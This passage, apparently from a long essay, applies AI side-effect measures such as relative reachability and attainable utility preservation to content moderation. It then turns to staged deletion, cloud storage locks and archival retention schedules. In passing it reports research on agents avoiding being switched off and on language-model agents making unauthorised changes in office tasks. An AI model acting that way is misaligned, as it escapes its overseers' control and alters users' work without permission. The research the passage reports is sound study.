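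A third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized for an action once, when it takes it, so it gains nothing by later undoing a rescue. This baseline misses delayed damage, which matters in moderation because platforms usually destroy a clip by hiding it and waiting. Suppose a platform erases hidden files after 90 days. Hiding a clip scores 0.033 on the day of the removal. The erasure on day 90 scores zero because it happens even if the system does nothing at that step, so the total penalty for destroying the clip is only the 0.033 for hiding it.

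The standard fix is a rollout, which simulates what happens later from both states and compares the results. This counts the coming purge as an effect of the decision to hide. If the simulation discounts each later day by 1%, a purge 90 days away counts for about 40% as much as an immediate one.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that even rollouts leave a gap. In its example, an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and opening the door will let the wind knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase as soon as it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gets no reward for closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with a world in which the agent never acted. For a system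 that has to hide a clip, the equivalent of closing the door is placing a hold before day 90, which the never-acted baseline rewards and the stepwise baseline doesn't.

### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability covers every state, including many that nobody would want to reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed comparing what the agent could still achieve. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, R₁ to Rₙ, in addition to the task itself. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Then:

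Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Both sums run over the auxiliary goals. R is the reward for the task, and λ (lambda) has the same role as β above. Dividing by the scale keeps the result from depending on the units the designer used to score the goals.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, reasoning that a broken vase gets in the way of every goal involving vases, so an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one. In their tests, five random goals were enough.

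AUP also penalises gains in ability, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. But counting gains makes the measure separate hiding from destruction less sharply. In the clip example, with one auxiliary goal for each state and the same reachability values, the penalty for hiding rises to 0.067 and the penalty for destruction to 0.667, so the ratio of destruction to hiding falls from nineteen to ten. AUP would also penalise recovering a file that everyone thought was lost.

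### What the gridworld experiments found

The early evidence comes from gridworlds, small simulations in which an agent moves around a board one square at a time. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, and a slightly longer path pushes it to the side. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either path, so a penalty based only on getting back to the baseline state did not distinguish between them, and the agent cornered the box whichever baseline Krakovna and colleagues used. With penalties based on relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent took the longer path.

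These results are a best case. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a score representing the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not observe. A real designer has no such score to tune against.

Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds, which featured the box, a pedestrian, an off-switch, the vase on the belt and a moving pallet. AUP achieved the best outcome in all five, relative reachability in three and an ordinary learner in two. The team credited AUP's stepwise baseline and its penalty on gains, and expected relative reachability to pass all five with the same two choices, so the results don't quite show that auxiliary goals work better than reachability. They also found that the agent never finished when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, and with it the agent's chance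 of achieving any auxiliary goal, so the penalty outweighed the reward.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) rewarded an agent for staying able to do possible future tasks, which in a predictable world creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They tested this on puzzles where the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by wedging boxes against walls. With two boxes, an exact calculation eliminated the side effects. With three boxes, a puzzle still far simpler than a video platform, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent using a neural-network approximation instead caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no safeguard.

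### Larger environments and language models

Wainwright and Eckersley built a bigger test, a game called SafeLife in which living patterns grow and collapse across a large grid. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they judged that both measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli got AUP to work in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, produced by a small neural network trained on observations of an agent moving at random. Side effects fell to 28% and 39% of an ordinary agent's level in two tasks, but only to 63% and about 75% in the other two. When the researchers raised the penalty weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

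Other researchers have tried to learn irreversibility from experience instead of calculating it. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) trained a function whose value rises over time in recordings of an agent acting at random. Vases break in such recordings and never mend, so states with more broken vases get higher values, and a step that raises the value sharply is probably hard to undo. The method needs no baseline, but it depends on whose behaviour is recorded. If the recordings showed someone repairing pottery, the function could give higher values to states with fewer broken vases. *Learning to Undo* (2025) also estimates how reversible each action is and penalises an action more when the estimate is lower.

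*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that learned travel times between situations from recorded episodes. No episode showed an agent climbing out after falling through ice, so the learned time for getting out grew very large, even though nobody had labelled the fall as a failure. The planner had the highest average success rate across nine simulated tasks. Moderation logs would be harder to learn from, because a log in which nobody ever restored a certain kind of file looks the same whether restoring it was impossible or nobody tried.

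For language-model agents, researchers have mostly kept the idea but dropped the calculation over states. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept AUP's comparison with a cautious default action but replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from reviewing models. *POLAR* (2026) gives each tool call a reversibility score between 0 and 1, and *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts tool calls into recovery classes. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that once an agent has taken a step nobody can undo, the resulting loss can be reduced only by changing the tools to make the step reversible or delay it, not by improving the agent's planning or prompt. This argument applies equally to moderation.

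Measuring severity is still an open problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, most since replaced by newer versions, on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of 2,211 runs, the model changed something the user had not authorised. The benchmark records whether a change was authorised and whether outsiders could see it, but not how much harm it did, so cancelling a whole series of meetings can count no more than adding a stray comment. A policy of asking for confirmation cut violations by 52–71% in three models, but also lowered their task completion by 13–17 percentage points. An overly strong penalty in SafeLife also reduced task completion.

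### What an open option is worth

A reachability penalty counts every lost option without establishing what any of them was worth. Economists had studied the value of lost options much earlier. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a stretch of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. A planner who decides using only the average estimate of the land's future value will develop too readily. A planner who waits can still build later, and may by then have better information that would have come too late to use if they had already built. Keeping the choice open therefore has value beyond the expected value of the land. Claude Henry made a closely related argument the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

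The same reasoning works for a hidden video. Suppose there is a 2% chance that it is evidence, in which case keeping it permanently would be worth 100. Storing it until investigators have had time to look costs 1, and storing it permanently after that costs another 4. A platform that has to decide today would erase the video, because keeping it has an expected benefit of 2 and a cost of 5. A platform that can wait pays 1 now, and pays the other 4 only if the video turns out to be evidence, in which case it gains 100. The average result of waiting is 0.02 × 96 − 1, or 0.92, which is better than erasing the video now (0) or committing now to keep it forever (−3).

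Chowdhury and colleagues give an example of the same thing in robot planning. Two doors each lead to a goal in 10 steps, but one of them, chosen at random, is locked, and trying it first adds 8 steps. Guessing takes 14 steps on average. If the robot first walks 2 steps out of its way to a switch that shows which door is locked, it takes 12 steps in total. A planner that has to fix its whole route in advance can't benefit from the switch.

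If nobody will learn anything about the video in the meantime, though, waiting just loses 1. Keeping a file can also do permanent harm, because nobody can undo a leak that identifies a witness. A 1% chance of a leak that does 100 worth of damage lowers the average result from 0.92 to slightly below zero. The economists' argument favours delay when erasing is the only irreversible option, which isn't always true for stored material.

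### Applying the measures to moderation

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so destroying a spam clip incurs the same penalty, 0.633, as destroying a massacre video. Since spam makes up most of what platforms remove, almost all the penalty would come from files nobody will ever want. Krakovna and colleagues suggested adding a weight for each state, perhaps learned from human feedback, but left this for future work. Somebody would still have to decide which files deserve more weight, a judgment that moderation software already makes badly.

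Weights also magnify the penalty that discounting puts on hiding a file. If a suspected massacre video gets a weight of 1,000, the penalty for hiding it rises from 0.033 to 33, and the system may leave it on public view. The penalty would then discourage removal most strongly for the videos that most need to be both hidden and kept. Undiscounted reachability avoids this because hiding a recoverable file incurs no penalty at any weight.

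The formula also gives odd results with more than one file. Ten clips with three possible states each have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, joint states. Without discounting, destroying one clip makes two-thirds of them unreachable. Destroying a second removes two-thirds of the rest, which adds only 0.22 to the penalty, and destroying the tenth adds about 0.00003. The measure was meant to distinguish one broken vase from a hundred, but it would add almost no penalty for a platform's thousandth destroyed video. Scoring each file separately and adding up the results fixes this.

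Even with a good baseline, designers need to take care with other people's deletions. When a user presses "delete", the platform's software erases the file. If the baseline is a world in which the software does nothing, the file survives there, so carrying out the user's request counts as damage. The designer therefore has to specify that the software honours valid requests in the baseline. Posts designed to expire after a day create the opposite problem. They disappear in the baseline too, so erasing one an hour early counts as almost no damage, even if it shows an air strike.

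Finally, no score can include a loss that the model leaves out. If the model has a state for the video file but none for its upload time, erasing the upload time doesn't change the score, even though upload times helped to convict Haisam Omar Sakhanh in Sweden. If the model treats closing a channel as one change, losing 20,000 videos can score the same as losing one.

Having a language model write the model of the situation doesn't solve this yet. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to turn descriptions of simple games into formal models. Of 135 attempts, 134 passed a strict check that they ran and were consistent, but only 28 matched the reference version exactly. Some mismatches were harmless differences in detail. On open-ended situations, which are closer to moderation, four of the five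 language models mostly left out things they should have included. As Djaffal and colleagues point out, software computes reversibility from the model, not the situation, so an omission changes the safety score.

### What a designer can use today

None of these experiments involved a moderation system, and nobody should expect one trained on an AUP penalty to spare evidence. The useful parts don't require training.

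A designer can draw the three-state diagram for every kind of thing the platform stores, including comments, upload times and whole accounts, and mark which steps somebody can reverse. Undiscounted reachability then reduces to a yes-or-no rule. The software may take those steps, and any other step needs a separate decision. This rule needs no value for β and still lets the platform hide anything.

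The designer should also treat a timer as part of the action that starts it. If a hidden clip will be purged after 90 days unless someone intervenes, the system's logs and approval rules should treat hiding it as a scheduled destruction. To measure the loss, the designer should compare the outcome with what would have happened if the moderation system had never touched the clip, including any deletions users would have made themselves.

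For a scorecard, a company can report a simple count of destroyed files next to prevalence. It can add rough weights later, for example for footage from a war zone, as long as they affect only how readily it destroys files, not how readily it hides them. The option-value calculation is worth doing by hand for a whole category of files, because the company has to write down the chance that a file matters, the downside of waiting and who is expected to learn anything in the meantime.

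## Taking content out of view without destroying it

Staged deletion lets software hide posts while someone else decides what to erase. The platform captures the post, hides it, moves it into quarantine and writes a tombstone, a small permanent record that the post existed. The post stays in quarantine for a retention period. The platform then checks whether anyone has placed a hold on the post, and erases it only if someone with separate authority approves.

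The European Union's 2021 regulation on terrorist content already requires platforms to preserve what they remove under it for six months, so that users can challenge the removal and police can investigate.

### Capturing the post

A video file alone may prove little. The Swedish prosecutor in the Sakhanh case needed upload times as well as pictures. A useful capture includes:

- the original upload, with any time, location and device data that the camera embedded in it
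- the caption and the comments, where people may name the street or the dead
- the account's name, identifier and contact details, with its log-in records
- the times of upload, publication, any edits and removal
- any location the user tagged, kept apart from the camera's own coordinates
- the classifier's score, the threshold, the version of the model and the rule it applied.

The EU regulation also covers "related data" that would otherwise disappear with the post. Its examples are the uploader's identity, log-in and log-off times, and the IP address; they do not include comments or classifier scores.

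A score is hard to interpret without the threshold it was compared against. In 2025 Meta tuned its systems to "generally require a much higher degree of confidence" before a takedown, according to its *Human rights report* (2026). A clip with the same score could therefore have been removed one year and left up the next. If the platform has stored both numbers, it can later find the removals that would not meet its current threshold.

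Capturing a post before hiding it gives the fullest record, because people may still be commenting, but if the capture program stalls, a post such as a beheading video stays visible. Hiding first is safer for viewers and loses little, as long as hiding changes only who can see the post. The software should then confirm that the captured copy opens before it starts any deletion timer. If the capture fails, the post stays hidden. A clip that software blocks at upload has no comments or viewers, but the company has received the file and can capture it the same way.

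### Quarantine

Quarantine works best as a separate storage account with its own administrators. A "hidden" flag in the main database is cheaper and makes appeals quicker, but anything that damages the main database also damages the hidden posts.

The moderating model should be able to put files into quarantine but not change or delete them. Otherwise a single faulty update could hide a month of footage and then erase it. It is less clear whether the model should be able to read the files. A company may want its models to learn from removed posts, and Discord, a chat platform, gives this as one reason for keeping some public posts after users delete them. A company may also want to rescan old removals after correcting a bad classifier. But staff can export a training set, and a separate read-only program can do the rescanning. Blocking repeat uploads requires only hashes of the files. For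 terrorist content, the EU regulation allows access to the preserved copies only for challenges to the removal and for work on terrorist offences, which seems to leave little room for training.

The platform also has to decide whether uploaders can still download their own posts once they are hidden. Download access would have helped Abdulsalam, the photographer from al-Bab whose hard drive burned. It would also let perpetrators recover their videos, though most probably have the originals. A platform could allow downloads by default and refuse them for material that is illegal to possess.

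### The tombstone

A tombstone should record an identifier, the dates of upload and removal, the rule that was applied, the system or person that applied it, and whether the file still exists. If the platform later erases the file, it should add the date of erasure and the name of the person who approved it to the tombstone. The full context stays in quarantine with the file, so the tombstone can be kept after both are erased without holding much personal data.

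Tombstones can be public or private. The preamble to the EU regulation suggests replacing removed content with a message that the platform took it down under the regulation. Such messages would let link checkers distinguish moderation from voluntary deletion. But if every platform removal left one, a dead link without one would show that the owner had deleted the post, and a soldier searching an activist's phone could draw the same conclusion. It would be safer to show the public one neutral message for both cases and give the details to the uploader and to vetted investigators.

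### The clock, holds and the decision to destroy

The right length for a retention period depends on the material, but its start date matters too. YouTube's *Channel or account terminations* gives creators up to a year to appeal after losing a channel. If a one-year retention period began on the day of removal, a creator who appealed on the last day could win after the platform had erased the videos. The period should therefore start when the appeal ends or, if no one appeals, when the deadline passes.

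The software should check for holds immediately before it erases each file, because a list drawn up on Monday and used on Friday would miss a hold placed on Wednesday. If the system that records holds is down, the software should erase nothing.

An ordinary system permanently deletes a removed file when its timer expires, without anyone's approval. A person could instead approve deletions in batches. Approving every file individually would be the most cautious option, but batches are more realistic, since TikTok alone removed about two million videos a day between April and June 2026. A reviewer outside the moderation team sees how many files are in the batch, which rules they broke, and which languages and places they come from, and looks at a random sample. The reviewer can then approve deleting the spam and keep the footage from a war. For violent and extremist material, a second approver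 from another department adds little work, since both are approving whole batches. Neither approver should be responsible for the storage budget.

### Storage tools and their gaps

Cloud providers already sell most of the components needed to remove content from view without destroying it. The table gives the retention periods for Google Cloud's soft delete and for Object Lock, the write-once storage sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Versioning and snapshots are general techniques that many providers offer.

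| Tool | What it does | How long it lasts | What it fails to protect against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | Keeps a deleted file in a recoverable state | 7 days by default; adjustable from 7 to 90 | Deletion of the whole project; any request after the window closes |
| Versioning | Keeps the old version when somebody overwrites or deletes a file | Until a person or a rule deletes the old version | A command that deletes a specific version |
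| Snapshots | Save the state of a disk or database at one moment | Whatever the operator sets | Loss of anything uploaded and deleted between two snapshots |
| Write-once, governance mode | Blocks deletion by most users | Whatever the operator sets | Deletion by staff with permission to bypass the lock |
| Write-once, compliance mode | Blocks deletion by every user | Whatever the operator sets | Deletion of the provider account itself |

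Soft delete works well for reversing accidental deletions but poorly as a quarantine. According to Google Cloud's *Soft delete*, users can only list or restore a soft-deleted file. To view it, they must restore it, which creates a new live copy in the same storage bucket as the original. Changes to the retention period also apply only to files deleted afterward. This prevents anyone from shortening the period for files already soft-deleted, but it also means that a platform that lengthens the period when a war breaks out can't extend it for footage deleted the week before.

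A designer also cannot assume that soft delete is on. Google Cloud enables it by default, but customers pay to store deleted data until the retention period ends, and they can turn the feature off by setting that period to zero. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, turned it off because of the extra charge and relied on backups that expire after seven days. Customers of Tigris, a smaller provider, have to turn on its version, *Soft Delete*, themselves.

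Write-once storage suits a longer quarantine. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes an "event hold", which keeps a file locked while the hold is on and for a fixed period after somebody releases it. A platform could release the hold when an appeal ends, so that the file stays locked for a year from that day. AWS also offers a legal hold with no expiry date, but anyone with permission to place one can also remove one, so the moderation system shouldn't have that permission.

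Compliance mode is stronger than governance mode, but operators can only lengthen a compliance lock, so a platform that later learns it must destroy a file can't do so until the lock expires. One compromise is to lock files for a few months at a time and extend the lock automatically. If the extension program fails, the files become deletable, but nothing erases them without a further command. Governance mode with a separate team holding the bypass permission is simpler, and probably the better choice for mixed material.

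### What the platforms say they keep

Meta has not published how many days it keeps posts it removes under its rules. In *Mistreatment of Armenian Prisoners of War Video* (2023), Meta told its Oversight Board that it keeps such posts for "certain periods of time", which allow for appeals and may often give investigators time to make requests. ConductAtlas, a site that archives platforms' terms, quotes Meta's privacy policy as setting retention "on a case-by-case basis". The terms of service, also excerpted there, allow up to another 90 days to remove deleted content from backups, but it isn't clear whether this clause covers posts removed by moderation.

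Meta has a special arrangement for keeping potential evidence of atrocities. The consultancy BSR had recommended that Meta find ways to store material victims might need in later legal proceedings, even where no law required it. In *H1 2024 Bi-Annual Report on the Oversight Board*, Louise Turner (2024) announced that Meta had finished developing an approach to retaining potential evidence of war crimes. A month later, Meta (2024) explained that international courts and accountability mechanisms could ask it to retain data for longer if the data was relevant to their ongoing investigations. The Oversight Board had asked for a public protocol with criteria and retention periods, but Meta promised the board a confidential briefing and said it would look for opportunities to tell the public more. Meta's (2025) final update on BSR's recommendations doesn't address the subject.

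This improves on 2020, when Facebook told Human Rights Watch only that the law required it to delete removed content eventually. But investigators still need an open investigation and a reason to ask for particular data before an unpublished deadline passes. They will rarely have both in time for a clip that software removed before anyone saw it.

Other companies' published preservation periods mostly apply to police requests. Meta's *Information for law enforcement authorities* offers to preserve account records for 90 days while investigators obtain the legal papers. TikTok offered the same in 2023. Discord preserves records for 90 days, with a 90-day extension and sometimes longer. YouTube reinstates a removed video if the appeal succeeds, according to its *Appeal a Community Guidelines strike or video removal*, but setting an appeal deadline doesn't commit YouTube to keeping the file.

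Discord gives the most specific periods for ordinary retention. It may keep public posts for 180 days to two years after a user deletes them, and it stores database backups for 30 to 45 days. Companies write these policies to tell users how long their data might stay on a server, not to promise that it will be kept that long. An investigator needs a guaranteed minimum, which the EU regulation sets for terrorist content.

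### A request on day 200

Suppose a platform removes a video of an execution, and the uploader never appeals. On day 200, a witness tells a foreign prosecutor about the video, and the prosecutor asks the company to preserve it. The table compares a 90-day purge, with backups that last another 90 days, to staged deletion with a one-year period that, for simplicity, starts on the day of removal.

| Day | 90-day purge | Staged deletion, one-year period |
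|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software hides the video and starts the timer | Software captures and hides the video, moves it to quarantine and writes a tombstone |
| 90 | The platform erases the stored file | The video stays in quarantine |
| 180 | The last backup expires | The video stays in quarantine |
| 200 | The request arrives and the company has nothing to preserve | Staff find the tombstone and place a hold |
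| 365 | | The retention period ends, but the hold blocks destruction |

Several apparent safeguards would not have saved the video under the 90-day purge. Adding Google Cloud's longest soft-delete window would have kept it only until day 180. The EU's six-month preservation period, if the regulation applied, would have ended by about day 184. A court or other authority can extend that period, but only for a pending challenge to the removal, so prosecutors have to obtain the material they need within the six months.

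Staged deletion can still fail after the request if the hold expires by itself. A 90-day hold placed on day 200 lapses on day 290, while the retention period is still running, but one extension moves the lapse to day 380, after that period has ended. A prosecutor may need a treaty request to another government to obtain the contents of an account, and if that takes more than six months, the platform can erase the video while the request is pending. Under TikTok's 2020 guidelines, archived by the University of North Texas, the company offered a 90-day hold with one extension, and might then delete the data if no formal legal process had arrived. A hold should instead stay in force until a named person lifts it, with a reminder every few months so that forgotten holds don't accumulate.

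The obvious objection to keeping removed videos for a year is that they take up about four times as much space as 90 days' worth. At TikTok's recent rate, the platform would have to store about 755 million videos (some 7.5 petabytes if the average file is 10 megabytes) instead of 186 million. Most of these are probably spam and the like, which it could erase much sooner. The same request on day 400 would still fail under both systems.

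### How staged deletion fails

Deleting a database record often erases everything attached to it. If posts belong to accounts, closing an account can erase all its posts, including those in quarantine. The sign is a burst of simultaneous erasures, or a quarantine that holds fewer files than its tombstones list. Giving each quarantined post its own copy of the account details, with no link to the live account, prevents the loss. Discord avoids the problem by keeping posts up when users delete their accounts but removing the connection to the author, so the pictures survive without the evidence of who posted them.

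The same cascade can happen at the cloud provider. Deleting a Google Cloud project makes its soft-deleted files unrecoverable, and deleting an AWS account is the only way to destroy files under a compliance lock. Google Cloud recommends putting a lien on the project, which blocks its deletion, or keeping important backups in a different project. A copy with a second provider would protect against the deletion of either a project or an account.

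Backups usually expire without any error message. The program that makes them reports success every night, even while older copies that are still needed expire. Often the first sign is a failed restore. A platform can catch this earlier by tracking the age of the oldest file it can still recover and raising an alarm when that age falls below the retention period.

A backup that the moderation system can delete with its own credentials offers little protection against that system, or against an intruder who has taken it over. This weakness can go unnoticed until someone exploits it, so the operator has to test for it by placing a dummy file in quarantine and trying to destroy it from the moderation account. On AWS, an ordinary delete command returns a success message even when the file is locked, because it only adds a marker that hides the file. The tester has to specify the exact version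 of the file, and should then get "Access Denied". The AWS web console also includes the bypass instruction in its requests by default, so staff with the bypass permission can destroy a governance-locked file there without adding the instruction themselves.

Finally, a platform may preserve the wrong copy. Video sites usually convert uploads into smaller versions for playback, and conversion can strip out the camera's time and location data. If the quarantine holds only the playback version, the video will look fine until somebody looks for the embedded data or compares the file's hash with the one computed at upload. By then the platform may have erased the original as a duplicate, so it has to check the file when it quarantines it.

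## Deciding what to keep and for how long

When a retention period ends, somebody has to decide which quarantined files to destroy. Archivists make the same decision about paper records when they judge which are worth keeping and for how long, a process they call *appraisal*. Modern archives destroy most of what they appraise. *Archival Sampling*, an article by Lewinson from the US National Archives, calls selection "the basic archival task" because an organisation produces more records than a typical archive's staff can manage or researchers can use.

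### How archivists choose

The British archivist Hilary Jenkinson, who wrote his manual in response to the mass of paper left by the First World War, thought archivists should not choose which records to keep. A clerk files a letter because the office needs it, with no thought of historians, and Jenkinson believed this made the file impartial evidence. He thought an archivist who picked out the interesting letters would spoil that impartiality, and would probably pick badly, because nobody knows what later researchers will want. Tschan (2002), in *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal*, quotes his denial that any "qualities of scholarship or experience" would let someone choose with certainty. Jenkinson therefore left the destruction of records to the office that had created them.

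In *What is Past is Prologue* (1997), the Canadian archivist Terry Cook objected that this approach would let a president like Richard Nixon destroy any record that reflected badly on his conduct. On a video platform, it would leave the choice to the company that removed the post and pays to store it, or to an uploader such as the US-led coalition, which took down its own strike videos. Jenkinson's doubts about prediction are harder to dismiss. Battle videos helped convict Haisam Omar Sakhanh, but few people sorting through removed footage in 2012 would have kept them for their upload times.

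The main opposing view came from Washington, where federal records were growing by 600,000 metres a year by 1943. In *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records*, Schellenberg (1956) argued that archivists had to choose what to keep, because no government could afford to keep everything and scholars could not find their way through it if one did. Schellenberg accepted that the standards for choosing could never be exact.

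Schellenberg held that records have *evidential value* if they show how an agency was organised and what it did, and *informational value* if researchers can use them to learn about the people, places and events the agency dealt with. A platform holds records of both kinds. Its rulebooks, thresholds, model versions and removal logs are evidence of how it moderated, and they take up so little space that it can keep them permanently. Selection can greatly shrink even evidential records. Schellenberg describes a wartime price-control agency that cut the records of its main programmes to less than 1% by keeping chosen types from every level, national to local.

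The videos have informational value, for which Schellenberg proposed tests of uniqueness, form and importance. An archivist should settle uniqueness and form first, because those two tests depend on facts that can be checked. Software can do much of this checking for video. It can compare a removed clip's perceptual hash with the hashes of copies in outside archives, and it can select an original upload with the camera's data over a copy recorded off a screen. If a thousand accounts post the same execution video, the platform can keep the best copy and the account data for all thousand. Importance is harder to judge, and Schellenberg, who called it "imponderable", did not believe that any technique could make the judgment mechanical.

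Cook thought it was a mistake to start appraisal with the records. *Building an Archives* (Cook, 1996) cites a mid-1980s estimate that each Canadian government archivist had the equivalent of two million books to appraise every three years, counting only paper. Under *macro-appraisal*, the archivist first decides which government functions and offices matter most, and only then looks at what those offices produced, reading some of the records to test the decision. Canada's national archive adopted the method in 1991, and Library and Archives Canada's *A brief history of the LAC macroappraisal methodology for government records* says the archive still uses an updated version.

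A platform can do the equivalent by deciding which events need documenting before anyone looks at a clip. When the RSF took El Fasher in October 2025, a few people who knew the war could have ordered the company to keep everything it removed from accounts posting in or about the city. That would have taken them an afternoon, whereas watching a million 30-second clips would take about 8,300 hours. The method fails for a massacre that nobody outside the area has heard of yet. It also requires some idea of where a clip came from, which uploaders may have good reason to hide.

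Other archivists have asked whose records get lost. Carter, in *Of Things Said and Unsaid*, argues that archives mostly keep what powerful groups produce, and that the resulting gaps make it harder for everyone else to seek redress. Carter borrows the South African archivist Verne Harris's description of an archive as a "sliver of a sliver of a sliver" of what once existed. *Dusting for Fingerprints* proposes giving extra weight to records that oppressed people made to document and resist their oppression. Schellenberg's uniqueness test can lead to much the same policy. An air force keeps its own footage of a strike, but a resident's phone video may be the only other record, so a platform that wants to preserve both sides of the event has to be more careful with the resident's video.

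Carter also warns that some groups stay out of archives by choice. An activist in hiding may want a video permanently deleted, and privacy law sometimes gives people the right to demand that.

### Schedules, authorities and logs

*The Paper Chase* describes how offices without a system let old files pile up until the cost becomes a problem, then thin them out with more or less ad hoc decisions. Governments replaced this with retention schedules, which list each class of record, how long to keep it and what happens to it afterwards.

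In the United States, the National Archives and Records Administration divides federal records into permanent ones, which have archival value, and temporary ones, which it has approved for destruction "after a specified event or period of time". The agency that holds the records therefore needs its approval to destroy them. Canada calls this permission a disposition authority, and many other countries call it a disposal authority. Under the rules that Canada's archive approved in 2001, an archivist with no stake in freeing up storage space had to support each authority with a written appraisal report explaining why the records could be destroyed.

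The office should then log each destruction, recording the authority it relied on, the class, date range and quantity of the records, the date and method of destruction, and the name of the person who approved it. A platform that writes tombstones already has an entry for every item, but it still needs a log entry for each batch so that an auditor can compare the number of files approved for destruction with the number of tombstones marked "erased". If there are more of these tombstones than approved files, something outside the approved process is deleting files.

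A platform's schedule could look like the one below. The periods are illustrative, and laws that require preservation or erasure would override them.

| Class of removed material | Clock starts | Keep for | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and scams | When the appeal ends or its deadline passes | 30 days | Destroy in batches, keeping one file in 1,000 |
| Graphic violence or extremism, no known link to a listed event | When the appeal ends or its deadline passes | 180 days | Select; keep selected files for ten years |
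| Anything linked to a listed war or massacre | When the conflict ends | 10 years | Review by people who know the conflict |
| All posts from a closed account | When the account's last appeal ends | The longest period that applies to any post in it | Treat each post by its own class |
| Rules, thresholds, model versions, tombstones and logs | Not applicable | Permanently | Not applicable |

The company should not be able to shorten these retention periods on its own. An outside archive or a panel of investigators and historians could approve the schedule, as NARA does for federal agencies. The schedule includes a sample of removed spam because the label is sometimes wrong. For example, software may mistake a video for spam because somebody posted it forty times to get attention.

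### What a selector saves and loses

In the schedule's "select" step, a program or a team picks out likely evidence. Suppose a platform has removed 1,000,000 videos, and 5,000 of them (0.5%) are evidence of serious crimes. Its selector recognises 80% of the evidence (its *recall*) and wrongly keeps 5% of the other videos (its false-positive rate).

The selector keeps 4,000 of the 5,000 pieces of evidence and 5% of the 995,000 other videos, which is 49,750. About one in 13 of the 53,750 files it keeps is evidence. The platform destroys the other 946,250 files, including 1,000 pieces of evidence.

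A random sample of the same size would contain only about 269 pieces of evidence, so even this mediocre selector keeps about 15 times as many. Lowering its threshold would save more. If that raised recall to 95% and the false-positive rate to 20%, the selector would keep 203,750 files and lose 250 pieces of evidence instead of 1,000. The platform would have to store 200 more files for each extra piece of evidence saved, but storing them is inexpensive.

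### What storage costs

Original uploads are larger than playback copies, so this estimate uses 20 megabytes for each one. A platform that removes a million videos a day adds 20 terabytes a day to its quarantine, which levels off at 3.6 petabytes if the platform keeps everything for 180 days.

Amazon launched its cheapest archive tier in 2019 at about $1 per terabyte per month. At that rate, storing 3.6 petabytes costs $3,600 a month, or about $43,000 a year. Writing and retrieving files costs extra, a second copy doubles the bill, and storage that returns files immediately can cost about twenty times as much. Even at five times the archive rate, a year's storage would cost $216,000, which is small for a company that handles a million removals a day. Storing the 200 extra files per piece of evidence for ten years would cost 48 cents.

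The table compares five policies for this imaginary platform. Storage is how much data the platform holds once the oldest files start to expire. The last column counts evidence from one day's million removals.

| Policy | Storage | Monthly cost at $1 per terabyte | Evidence left after one year, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for 180 days | 3.6 petabytes | $3,600 | 0 |
| Random 5.4% for ten years | 3.9 petabytes | $3,900 | 269 |
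| Selected files for ten years, the rest destroyed at once | 3.9 petabytes | $3,900 | 4,000 |
| Everything for 180 days, then selected files and 1% of the rest up to ten years | 8.0 petabytes | $8,000 | 4,010 |
| Everything for ten years | 73 petabytes | $73,000 | 5,000 |

Keeping everything briefly costs about as much as keeping selected files for a long time, so a platform can afford to do both. Doing both also lets the selector choose files later. On the day of removal, nobody may know that an air strike hit a particular street. By day 180, newspapers may have named the street, an outside archive may have asked for footage from it, and the company may have a better model.

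The 1% sample of about 9,460 rejected files adds almost no evidence, but it lets the platform measure what the selector misses. If reviewers watch every file in the sample and find ten pieces of evidence, the selector probably missed between 500 and 1,800 pieces in the full million.

Historians can also use samples for some purposes. Schellenberg thought that sampling suited the study of groups and general conditions, but not questions about a particular person. A random sample could show what kinds of war footage a platform removed in 2026, but would be unlikely to contain a specific clip that a prosecutor needs. Random sampling also breaks up material that belongs together. When the US National Archives cut the case files of a Depression-era farm loan programme to 3%, it kept all the files from typical counties in 134 farming areas. A platform could similarly keep everything it removed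 from certain towns in certain weeks, so that researchers could compare several views of the same event.

Schellenberg would have objected to the last row of the table. In 1944, experts agreed that the government need not save millions of wartime rationing forms to compile statistics from them. Schellenberg drew from the case the principle that nobody should keep masses of data indefinitely just because someone might use them. This objection is weaker now that storage is cheap and search software lets an investigator look for a place or a face without opening every file. Holding so much sensitive material is still dangerous.

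### When an item is worth keeping

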